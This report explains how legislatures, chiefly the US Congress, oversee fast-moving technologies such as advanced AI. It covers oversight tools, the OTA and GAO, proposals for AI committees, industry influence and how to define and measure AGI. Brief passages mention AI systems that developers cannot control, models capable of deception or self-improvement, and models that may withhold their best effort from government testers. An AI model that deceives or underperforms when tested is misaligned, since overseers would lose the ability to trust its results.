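# How National Legislatures Oversee Artificial General Intelligence and Other Fast-Moving Technologies

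## What legislative oversight is and why new technology strains it

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of how the executive uses the powers and money the legislature has given it, and of the results. The American practice is as old as Congress, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and staff. In 1792, in what most accounts treat as the first formal investigation of the executive, the House of Representatives set up a committee to find out how General Arthur St. Clair had lost nearly 700 soldiers to a coalition of Native American nations. President Washington's cabinet debated whether it had to hand over the papers. Washington cooperated, but he concluded that a president should share what the public good allows and may refuse the rest, and presidents still start from that position.

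A 1946 law required congressional committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field. Modern definitions of oversight are wider. The Congressional Research Service favours the political scientist Joel Aberbach's wording, which includes review while an agency is still carrying out a programme as well as review afterwards. The earlier review matters more for a technology that may have changed considerably by the time of the final evaluation.

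### The tools

Hearings are the most visible tool. A committee questions officials or outside experts in public, or behind closed doors when the subject is secret. If someone will not testify or provide documents voluntarily, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to do so. The US Supreme Court held in 1927 that this power is part of the power to make laws, though an inquiry has to serve some legislative purpose. Individual members have no subpoena power of their own.

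Legislatures also oversee agencies through reports, audits, budgets and confirmation hearings. A reporting requirement is a clause in a law that obliges an agency to send the legislature a report by a set date. US federal agencies must similarly publish a yearly list of their AI uses. For audits, Congress relies on inspectors general inside the departments and on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its own auditor, which since 1990 has kept a list of the government operations most at risk of waste, fraud and mismanagement. A committee that gets poor answers from an agency can cut its budget or forbid it to spend money on a particular purpose. Senate committees can also get promises from a president's nominees for senior posts at their confirmation hearings, and check later whether they kept them.

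Much oversight is informal, and a phone call from a staff member to an agency is often enough. Selin and Moore (2023) concluded in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

Oversight tools work differently where the majority in parliament forms the government. In these systems, the prime minister and cabinet sit in the legislature and depend on its confidence, as explained by GOPAC (2023), an international network of parliamentarians against corruption. In the American model, the president and cabinet cannot be members of the legislature and do not need its confidence. A parliament has more formal power because it can dismiss the government, but its majority rarely wants to bring down its own leaders, so the hard questions tend to come from the opposition and from more independent-minded committees. A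 separately elected congress may be controlled by the president's opponents, who then have both the motive and the legal power to investigate. That motive is much weaker when one party holds both branches.

Under Finland's usual majority governments, parliamentary committees change only the details of draft laws, according to SGI's comparative governance survey, *Legislative Capacity for Guiding Policy*. But the committees are small enough, and meet often enough, to monitor ministries effectively. This suggests that a parliament with little influence over legislation can still follow a technology, since doing so is mostly monitoring.

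### Police patrols and fire alarms

No legislature can watch everything, and *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of how lawmakers allocate their attention. In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative to find and discourage violations of its goals, as in the yearly hearings on agency budgets. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and then responds to the complaints. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of 2014, when Congress investigated and legislated after news organisations and an inspector general exposed long waits at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists.

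Fire alarms take less of lawmakers' time than patrols because other people do the monitoring. A patrol uses members' and staff time on every agency it visits, and most visits find little that a voter would notice. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) defines an alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that reaches the boss with little or no effort on the boss's part. Alarms also point lawmakers to problems that constituents already care about, which suits members seeking re-election. They can deter bad performance too, because an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave before anyone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that holds few patrols has not necessarily abandoned its job.

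The weakness is that the people who raise the alarm can mislead the overseer, and Cameron and Gordon review two ways this happens. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, so the overseer hears about only one kind of error. And a watcher with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. New technology adds a more basic difficulty, because people may not notice the problem at all. Veterans knew they were waiting, but a person whose claim software has marked as suspicious may get the same letter as everybody else and so have no idea that the software gave them anything to complain about.

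Oversight can change what agencies do, but the effect may be small. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, money that agencies pay out wrongly, which came to $247 billion in fiscal 2022. After a hearing, the share of such payments at the witness's agency fell in later years, but the average effect was roughly a tenth of what the White House budget office would count as a success. Across the audited programmes, the mean rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Committees do not choose their witnesses at random, so the hearings may not have caused the improvement, though Ban and Hill found no sign that earlier trends in payments predicted who got a hearing. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, is more encouraging, and argues that oversight has a significant effect on agencies that scholars have too often overlooked. Improper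 payments are also a favourable subject for oversight, because both parties want fewer of them and an auditor can count them in dollars. Neither is true of, say, an agency's judgement about when an AI system is safe enough to use.

### The pacing problem

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls the mismatch between technical change and the law the pacing problem. Marchant, a law professor, had coined the term a few years earlier for the title of a research grant. In his chapter, he documents exponential growth in fields such as computing power and DNA sequencing, and argues that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower in recent decades. For example, officials write privacy rules around current practices, and the rules no longer fit when those practices change.

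According to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024), policy analyst Adam Thierer attributes the widening gap to faster technological change, more eager public adoption, and growing political inertia as governments lose the ability to adapt.

Marci Harris, a former congressional staff member who co-founded the civic-technology company POPVOX, thinks Congress has three pacing problems, which she describes in an article in Canadian Government Executive. The familiar one is external. Congress lags behind changes in industry and society because it lacks the staff and advice to understand them. (It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.) The second is inter-branch, because Congress also lags behind the executive it is supposed to check. Harris finds this ironic, since Congress ordered much of the executive's progress through a run of laws from 2014 on that made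 agencies standardise their data and modernise their computer systems, while it neglected its own data and systems. The third is internal and concerns Congress's equipment and working methods. She describes staff keying in constituents' calls by hand and circulating requests for co-sponsors on paper.

The three make one another worse. Staff who lose hours to old systems have less time to learn about a new technology, and an agency that works from live data and algorithms is hard to supervise through annual reports. Congress has since made some effort, though on a small scale for an institution with thousands of employees. In April 2023 the House gave staff 40 ChatGPT Plus licences to experiment with, and that December the Senate authorised three chatbots for research and evaluation.

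### Too early or too late

Besides its speed, new technology poses what David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. Once the effects are plain, change has become expensive and slow. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

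*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, a 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, calls the dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a legislature able to pass a bill overnight in 1908 would have avoided the pacing problem and still not known what to put in the bill.

Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to buy requires some of the foresight that Collingridge rules out. He thinks some new technologies are more predictable than others, since the consequences of the 1990 electric car were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

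There is a reasonable case for legislating slowly, because early laws may be guesses and can lock in mistakes. Marchant gives an example in which Congress tied clean-air deadlines to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Applying the old requirements unchanged to a new standard would have been absurd.

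There is also evidence that late rules can work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags but often catches up. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-plant pollution, for example, fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as the rules tightened. Regulation catches up best when a technology causes harm in a familiar way, as chimney smoke does, and when the damage does not suddenly become irreversible. It does worst with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define, which describes AI fairly well.

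In the introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland takes the case for waiting seriously but gives two reasons against it. Lawmakers who follow a technology from early on understand it more easily when they have to act, and once a design has locked in, the law may be unable to impose an alternative that everyone agrees would have been better. These are mostly reasons to pay attention early rather than to legislate early, since a committee can hold hearings on a technology for years before it writes a rule.

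### Four technologies

*Artificial intelligence* is software that does things people need intelligence to do, and the most capable systems are large models that learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes general AI as able to perform a broad range of tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for. Today's leading models arguably meet the second definition already, but whether any of them meets the first is disputed. A law that mentions AGI therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

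*Hypersonic weapons* fly at five times the speed of sound or faster and can manoeuvre on the way. Long-range ballistic missiles also reach such speeds, but they follow a predictable arc. The two kinds of hypersonic weapon are glide vehicles, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide to the target, and cruise missiles, which are powered throughout the flight. Some analysts fear that the short warning and uncertain destination could push a government into a mistaken response. Others think little has changed, because Russia and China could already overwhelm American missile defences with their existing missiles.

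*Cryptocurrencies* are digital assets that people can send to one another without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record of transfers, called a blockchain, and uses cryptography to stop anyone spending the same coin twice. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, has no issuer. A stablecoin is usually issued by a company that promises to keep each token worth a fixed sum, typically one dollar. The term therefore covers both assets that nobody is in charge of and assets issued by a company that a regulator can inspect.

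*Quantum computers* calculate using the physics of very small things. An ordinary computer's bits are each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer's qubits can be in a combination of the two, which lets it solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets relies on one such problem, so American defence and intelligence agencies worry that an adversary will build a large quantum computer first. A tiny movement or change of temperature can disturb the qubits and ruin a calculation.

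For a legislature, the physics matters less than who builds the thing, who can see it and how fast it changes.

| | Who builds it | Who can see it | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | A small number of private companies, at the leading edge | Anyone can try the public products; only the companies see unreleased models and most of the testing | New models every few months |
| Hypersonic weapons | Defence contractors working for the military | Officials and lawmakers with access to secrets; the public sees budget lines and some test results | Years from first test to service |
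| Cryptocurrencies | Companies and volunteer programmers, in many countries | Anyone can read most of the big ledgers, but names and company accounts are harder to find | New tokens in a day, market collapses in hours |
| Quantum computing | Companies, universities and government laboratories | Specialists, who can read the published results; secret work stays hidden | Gradually, with a possible sudden effect once a machine can break encryption |

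These differences affect which kind of oversight can work. Cryptocurrency produces plenty of fire alarms because people who lose their savings complain, but they do so after the money has gone. A hypersonic missile programme that is late or does not work harms no member of the public who could report it, and the contractor is unlikely to volunteer the problem, so lawmakers have to patrol. Congress does have the advantage of funding the programme. Quantum computing has no victims yet, and an adversary that breaks a code will try to keep it secret. AI is a difficult case because its makers sell to both the public and the government, and a complaint about last year's model may reach a committee when the agency is already running its successor.

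## Deciding who in the legislature does the tracking

Legislatures need someone to follow a technology before complaints about it arrive, but few have decided who. A member of Congress with a question about a new AI model can ask a committee aide, a visiting scientist, the Congressional Research Service, the GAO or a company's lobbyist, and the lobbyist has the most reason to reply quickly.

Legislatures have tried several arrangements, often more than one at a time. In the table below, independence means freedom from party leaders, the executive and industry.

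| Arrangement | Cost to the legislature | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house technology office | About $22 million a year for the American one when it closed in 1995 | A year or two for a full study, months for a short briefing | Good while both parties run it, but one hostile majority can end it |
| Team inside the audit agency | A draft US bill proposes $13.4 million a year | Often a year or more; short summaries come sooner | Shares the auditor's reputation, and its political fights |
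| Committee staff | Salaries | Same day | They work for the chair or the senior opposition member |
| Outside fellows | Very little, since a scientific society or foundation usually pays | Same day, though most leave after about a year | Depends on who pays them and where they hope to work next |
| Standing committee for the future | Members' time and a few staff | Slow, with studies spread over a parliamentary term | Good, because few votes hang on its work |
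| Select or joint committee | A new staff and budget | Quick once it exists, but it needs a vote to set up | Party leaders usually choose the members |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and first funded it for fiscal 1974. It was a support agency, a nonpartisan body that works for the legislature, like the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It produced technology assessments, which are studies of what a technology can do, its possible effects and lawmakers' options for responding.

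Twelve members of Congress sat on OTA's board, six from each party and six from each chamber. Most studies began as a request from a committee chair, which the board approved or turned down. For each study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of scientists and people with a stake in the outcome. Panel members criticised the plan and the drafts but did not have to agree with the final text, so none could veto a finding. Other outside experts then read the draft, and the board had to approve its release. The reports set out several options and the likely results of each, generally without recommending one.

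By the end, OTA had a legal limit of 143 full-time staff, a changing group of contractors and a budget of $21.9 million, or more than $40 million in today's prices. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

*Fat City*, a 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro that the Reagan administration liked, called OTA an unnecessary agency that duplicated work done elsewhere in government. Some Republicans also thought it was biased against them. In 1984 an OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, concluded that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. This angered supporters of President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and cut off OTA's funding at the end of 1995, despite protests from a few of their own members. Congress never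 repealed the 1972 law, so a later majority could reopen the office through a spending bill. House Democrats tried to do this in 2019 but failed.

The criticism that matters most for fast-moving technology is that the reports came too late. A full assessment commonly took a year and a half to two years. A House of Representatives lasts only two years, so by the time a study arrived, the chair who asked for it could easily have lost the post, or the committee could already have voted on the bill. Much of the delay came from the panels and outside reviews that made the reports trustworthy. The delay was tolerable for a study of acid rain, but a two-year study of AI would describe models that the companies had long since replaced.

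The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) partly made up for the length of its studies by giving briefings and publishing shorter papers while a study was still running. A legislature that wanted such an office today could rely on those and keep the long studies for questions that change slowly, such as how to assign liability or how a technology affects jobs over a decade. OTA also had few defenders in Congress when members voted to defund it, probably in part because it worked mainly for committee chairs and had little contact with most members.

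### Parliaments that kept a technology office

European parliaments copied the American idea and have mostly kept it. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 on private donations. Parliament later took over its funding and made the office permanent in 2001. POST has a small staff, and a board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees it. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of a few pages that outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on three-month placements write many POSTnotes.

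POST costs far less than OTA did, and a POSTnote can reach members in time for a debate, but POST does less original analysis. A POSTnote summarizes what researchers already know and where they disagree. If nobody outside the companies has studied a question, as often happens with the newest AI models, members can learn little more than that from the note.

Other countries divide the work differently. In France, members of both chambers write the reports themselves with staff support, so they understand the politics and can take findings directly to a committee. The German parliament contracts the work out to a research institute in Karlsruhe. These offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network. This helps small offices because they can use each other's studies. A French report on quantum computing is nearly as useful in Oslo as in Paris, except for the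 parts on national law.

Finland has gone furthest in making members themselves responsible for tracking technology. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. The committee has 17 members from across the parties and rarely handles bills. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee also commissions its own studies of new technologies.

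Members of Finland's Committee for the Future can explore a subject for years without anybody winning or losing a vote, and they carry what they learn into their other committees. But ministers lose nothing by ignoring a committee that controls neither bills nor money. This matters less in Finland because, as the SGI survey found, its ordinary committees already monitor the ministries well. In a legislature with weak monitoring, a similar committee might hold interesting discussions that have little effect on ministers.

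### The audit agency as successor

In the United States, most of OTA's old work has passed to the GAO, which began with a small pilot in 2002 and in January 2019 created a full team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team grew from 49 staff in 2019 to 129 in 2022, according to *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group.

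That brings it close to OTA's old size, but it produces fewer studies. In testimony on the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Orice Williams Brown (2026), the acting head of the GAO, listed 44 technology assessments since 2019, including those still under way. That is about six a year, compared with about 30 studies a year from OTA. The gap is smaller than it looks, because OTA's total includes minor papers and the GAO's list leaves out its two-page explainers. Eight of the 44 concern AI, in fields such as drug development, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity. One covers blockchain and one covers quantum information. None covers hypersonic weapons, which the GAO's weapons auditors examine.

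At least 95% of the GAO's resources go to work that Congress has requested or required by law. This keeps the agency close to what members want, but it also means the GAO mostly studies things somebody in Congress has already thought to ask about. It is most likely to miss a technology that no committee has noticed yet. The GAO has begun to publish short papers on technologies that could matter later, including gene editing, manufacturing in space, neural implants and general-purpose robots.

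The team also depends on the budget of the whole agency. Congress gave the GAO $811.9 million in both 2025 and 2026 while pay and health insurance costs went up. For 2027 Brown asked for $860 million, 5.9% more, which would still support only 3,210 full-time posts, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that almost 200 people left after the budget fights of 2025, when the agency avoided a proposed 40% cut. Brown told House members that the losses may mean a longer wait before new work starts. That delay would be a serious problem for a committee trying to keep up with AI, even if the reports are as good as ever.

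On 30 April 2026 a House subcommittee approved a much deeper cut, in a bill that would take $200 million from the GAO and limit its right to sue for records. The watchdog group POGO, in *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, told appropriators that the agency would have to shed 1,000 employees. The full House committee advanced the cut in May, but it has not become law. In November, Senate Republicans published a draft with the full $860 million and no limit on lawsuits, as Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*.

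As of early December neither version is final. A stopgap that mostly repeats 2026 spending funds the government until 11 December. The law firm Akin noted in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) that the House had passed only three of the twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none. According to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the White House budget office has since sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap, to 31 March. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the House cut will probably not survive, though the GAO may have to wait months for its increase.

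Besides its money problems, the GAO lacks a permanent head. The comptroller general, who runs the agency, serves for 15 years, and a commission of ten members of Congress is supposed to recommend at least three candidates to the president. That review did not happen this time, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. President Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, whose spending freezes the GAO has repeatedly found unlawful. Ueland promised to be nonpartisan. The Republican senator James Lankford said the White House had followed the letter of the law, but he was less sure it had followed the spirit.

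A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO by eight votes to seven, on party lines, and it now awaits a vote by the full Senate. In a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party regards the leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." The letter was not about technology, but the warning applies there too, because few members can check a technical finding themselves and have to rely on the reputation of whoever made it.

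A team of technology experts inside a large auditor such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is harder to close than a separate office like the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress defunded in 1995. But the team can lose staff or credibility when the GAO is in a dispute over presidential spending unrelated to the team's work.

### Committee staff, fellows and AI tools

Support agencies can inform a committee, but the committee's own staff prepare the hearings, write most of the questions and draft the bills. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the GAO and the Congressional Research Service lost about a third of their employees between 1994 and 2015, and the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly half. A former science staffer said that members without enough help search Google, read Wikipedia and social media, and then cold-call "whichever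 expert they can get on the phone."

The federation adds that Congress now needs more technical knowledge. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which puts pressure on Congress to write more specific laws. Among other remedies, the group suggests lifting the cap of 18 staff for each member's office.

Hiring more committee staff would probably be the quickest improvement, since an aide who understands machine learning can tell the chair within the hour that an agency's answer makes no sense. But aides work for one party, and many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs, sometimes with the companies they used to question.

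Outside fellows fill part of the gap cheaply. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year. Fellows bring recent technical knowledge that career aides rarely have, but their year is usually about over by the time they have learned how Congress works. Their independence depends on the funder, because a company or foundation with strong views on AI may have a much greater interest in a particular AI bill than a broad scientific society does.

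AI tools could help a small staff do more, and the support agencies have started to use them. The Congressional Research Service has tested language models that draft bill summaries, a routine duty that takes up analysts' time. The GAO is building tools for its auditors and training staff to use them. Brown thinks some could suit other agencies of Congress, which compare experience in a Legislative Branch AI Working Group. But the departures were particularly damaging to the GAO's information technology group, which has to make the tools work.

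AI models are likely to help with this tracking, but unevenly. A model can read a thousand pages of agency reports overnight and point out where two of them disagree, but it cannot find out what the agency left out of all of them. Legislatures also buy these tools from the firms they oversee, so a committee investigating an AI company should know before it starts whether its search queries and draft questions pass through that company's computers.

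### Proposals to rebuild technical advice

Two 2026 draft bills from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, would strengthen the support agencies without creating another OTA. The commission is looking for members of Congress to sponsor them.

The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, one of the NSCEB drafts, would write the GAO's science and technology team into law for ten years, so that a future head of the agency could not dissolve it. The team would look ahead for important trends, offer a list of subjects at the start of each Congress and run a fellowship programme. The draft provides $13.4 million a year. At the average cost of about $233,000 per post in the GAO's 2027 request, that would pay for about 58 people, fewer than half of the team's 2022 staff. Unless the money were added to what the GAO already spends, the law would keep the team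 in existence but would not prevent it from shrinking.

The NSCEB's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, is meant to help members who do not know whom to ask. It would create a congressional science and technology advisor to pass questions to the right people at the Congressional Research Service or the GAO and do extra research when a question suits neither. The House Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose the advisor together, for a five-year term. Both officers normally come from their chamber's majority, so one party could choose the advisor alone when it holds both chambers. OTA's evenly divided board gave better protection against that.

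Other proposals are larger. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a hub of about 100 people inside the GAO team, with standing councils of outside experts whom staff would screen for conflicts of interest. The hub would serve ordinary members as well as committee leaders, which might also win it more support than OTA had. The group argues that researchers and lawmakers work together better when they have known each other for some time than when they rely on a rushed phone call before a vote. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, proposes bringing back OTA itself.

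All of these would give Congress better answers, but the experts would still have no power to compel companies or agencies to provide information, because in Congress that power belongs mainly to committees.

### A committee for AI

For this reason, several senators asked in 2026 for a committee devoted to AI. In September, the Democratic senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each asked for a bipartisan Senate select committee, which is a committee that a chamber sets up for a particular subject, often for a limited time. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports Luján's argument that AI cuts across the committees for national security, energy, communications, financial markets, employment and several other fields, so none of them sees the whole. He also thought that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn but could not sustain oversight.

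The record so far supports him on the last point. In 2024 a Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and that December a bipartisan House task force published a plan for AI legislation. According to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, such efforts have not moved bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. In November the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called for a committee of both chambers to act on AI that automates AI research, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

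The main obstacle to a select committee on AI is resistance from existing committees. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force, was pushing for a House select committee in February 2025. He told Axios (2025) that the policy committees feared "we want to steal their jurisdiction away," but denied wanting to do so. In November 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics.

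Some of this is surely turf-guarding, but the Commerce Committee already has staff who know the industry, and it can send a bill to the full Senate. Most select committees can only investigate and recommend, so they have to persuade the chairs whose jurisdiction overlaps with theirs. Luján wrote that his committee would complement the others and not displace them, but his letter did not say who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover, which a cautious chair would want to know.

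The United States has one important precedent for giving such a committee real power, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear technology for both chambers from 1946 to 1977. It could write legislation, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed, including on secret matters. Its members came to know more about nuclear technology than almost anyone else in Congress, but they also became champions of nuclear power, and critics came to regard the committee as part of the industry it was supposed to watch. An AI committee with the same powers could also become an advocate for its industry, especially if members who already like the industry are the most eager to join.

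A select committee could also become a party project. In a letter to party colleagues on 19 November, the Democratic senator Hickenlooper (2026) proposed one that would help the Senate keep pace and position Democrats "as the party Americans trust." That is normal language for such a letter, but a committee with that aim would struggle to get Republicans to accept its findings.

The question became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer, promised a bipartisan joint committee alongside stronger oversight by the existing ones (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer won on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. His spokeswoman had said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, which suggests he will work through the existing committees. House Democrats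 considered a select committee before the election. As of early December, neither chamber has created one.

A bipartisan bill from Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would instead set up a commission on AI and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. The commission would have ten members of Congress, others they would appoint, and outside experts. Its first report would be due seven months after the bill became law, and its final recommendations after thirteen. That is quicker than a typical OTA study, but the commission would finish just as its findings began to go out of date, and someone else would have to update them.

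### Telling when advice comes mainly from industry

Companies will supply much of the information whichever arrangement a legislature picks. Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to a figure Moran takes from the campaign group Issue One. That is roughly 350 lobbyists, or nearly three for every person on the GAO's science and technology team in 2022. Many of them work on tax or competition law, so the comparison overstates the imbalance on technical questions, though the imbalance may still be large enough to be a concern.

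Industry advice is often good, and companies may be the only source of advice on unreleased AI models. But a committee can come to rely on it without noticing. As a first check, the committee can list everyone who has briefed its members or staff on a subject over the past year, in public or in private, with each person's employer and main funders. Professors belong on the list too, since some consult for the companies. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose certain government money connected with the subject of a hearing, but a witness can leave out a research grant from an AI company.

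Private briefings matter most here because outsiders cannot count them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, when he invited technology leaders to meet senators. Closed meetings let members ask basic questions without embarrassment, and company employees may speak more freely, but outsiders cannot correct false claims they never hear. The Tech CONNECT draft's monthly off-the-record briefings by experts from industry and academia would repeat the problem unless Congress at least published the speakers' names.

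House Democrats' commission on AI is to develop its expertise "in partnership with the innovation community," along with other stakeholders and the relevant committees, according to an announcement from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren. The companies may deserve a place in that sentence, but it is odd to list them before the committees that oversee them.

Another sign is whether members have met the people who do the technical work. After a departing Anthropic researcher publicly warned in 2026 that AI companies were building systems they would not be able to control, the policy adviser Sam Silverman said in a Hindustan Times story that most politicians had never heard from a researcher. This is probably an exaggeration, since AI researchers have testified in Congress for years. Even so, a committee that knows a company's lobbyists well but none of its engineers has a gap it can fix fairly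 easily.

The most useful test is for staff to list the five or six technical claims that a bill depends on, such as how often a safety filter fails or how soon a machine might break current encryption, and record who checked each one and who paid for the check. If the company that made a claim also ran and paid for the only check, the committee should send the claim to the GAO or another support agency before putting it into law.

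## Tracking advanced AI and artificial general intelligence

Claims about how close the leading AI systems have come to matching people need an outside check more than any other technical claims about AI. Companies, officials and researchers disagree widely on this, partly because they mean different things by AGI. A committee can track progress without settling that dispute. It has to decide what it is looking for, choose a few measurements, get them from someone other than the developers, date each figure and agree beforehand which result will make it act.

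Congress's clearest attempt so far is section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The section orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI but leaves out several of these steps.

### Choosing a definition

In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a short bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Congress enacted most of the proposal that December but dropped the definition. The final text, as given in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), mentions AGI in four of the committee's six duties without defining it, though it does define "innovation ecosystem".

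Others have had to supply a definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's, under which AGI can equal or beat people at any task. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered another in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed addition to the next defence bill. Under his definition, AGI would "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", and he listed some of these, including nuclear and biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement.

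These similar-sounding definitions can classify the same model differently. Suppose a model proves new theorems and breaks into computer networks but fails at small jobs any office worker could do. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 to expect roughly this for several years (House Oversight Committee, transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). IBM's "any task" definition excludes that model. Harrigan's wording may include it, since the model beats experts in several of the domains he cares about. Under Rounds's wording, the answer depends on how one counts cognitive tasks and what "potential" means. A company could argue that no current model has that potential, and a critic could argue that nearly all do.

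Congress partly avoided the problem by making the Pentagon committee's first duty to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach AGI. Officials therefore cannot excuse themselves by saying that AGI is decades away. But the standard rises whenever a more advanced model is released. Read literally, it means the policy due in January 2027 need not cover any model released during 2026, because those models will already exist.

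A more useful idea in Harrigan's amendment is to make the Pentagon define "tiers" of AGI by what a system can do, for example in cyberattacks, deception or building more powerful AI. Testers can check for abilities like these, and the department could revise the tiers without a new law. The definitions would be internal, however, so Congress would have to ask to see them. Researchers at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI similarly try to avoid the argument over definitions by studying consequences, partly through simulations with officials.

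How precise the definition must be depends on its use. A study can use a loose definition, but a legal duty needs one that can settle whether a company has complied, and a ban needs one that is more precise still. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A court enforcing that ban would have to recognise such a system before anyone had finished building one.

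### What to measure

With a list of worrying abilities in hand, a committee can look for evidence of them. It has five main kinds to choose from.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who can produce it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right | Anyone with access to the model | Models outgrow the test, and a high score may not carry over to real work |
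| Task length | How long a job, in human working time, a model can finish alone | Specialist testers | The answer depends on the success rate and computing budget chosen |
| Government security tests | Whether a model can do something dangerous in a simulation | Government testers with access to the model | Simulations leave out real defences, and testers may not get the model's best effort |
| AI's share of AI research | How much of a developer's own work its models do | Mainly the developers | Nobody has agreed how to count it |
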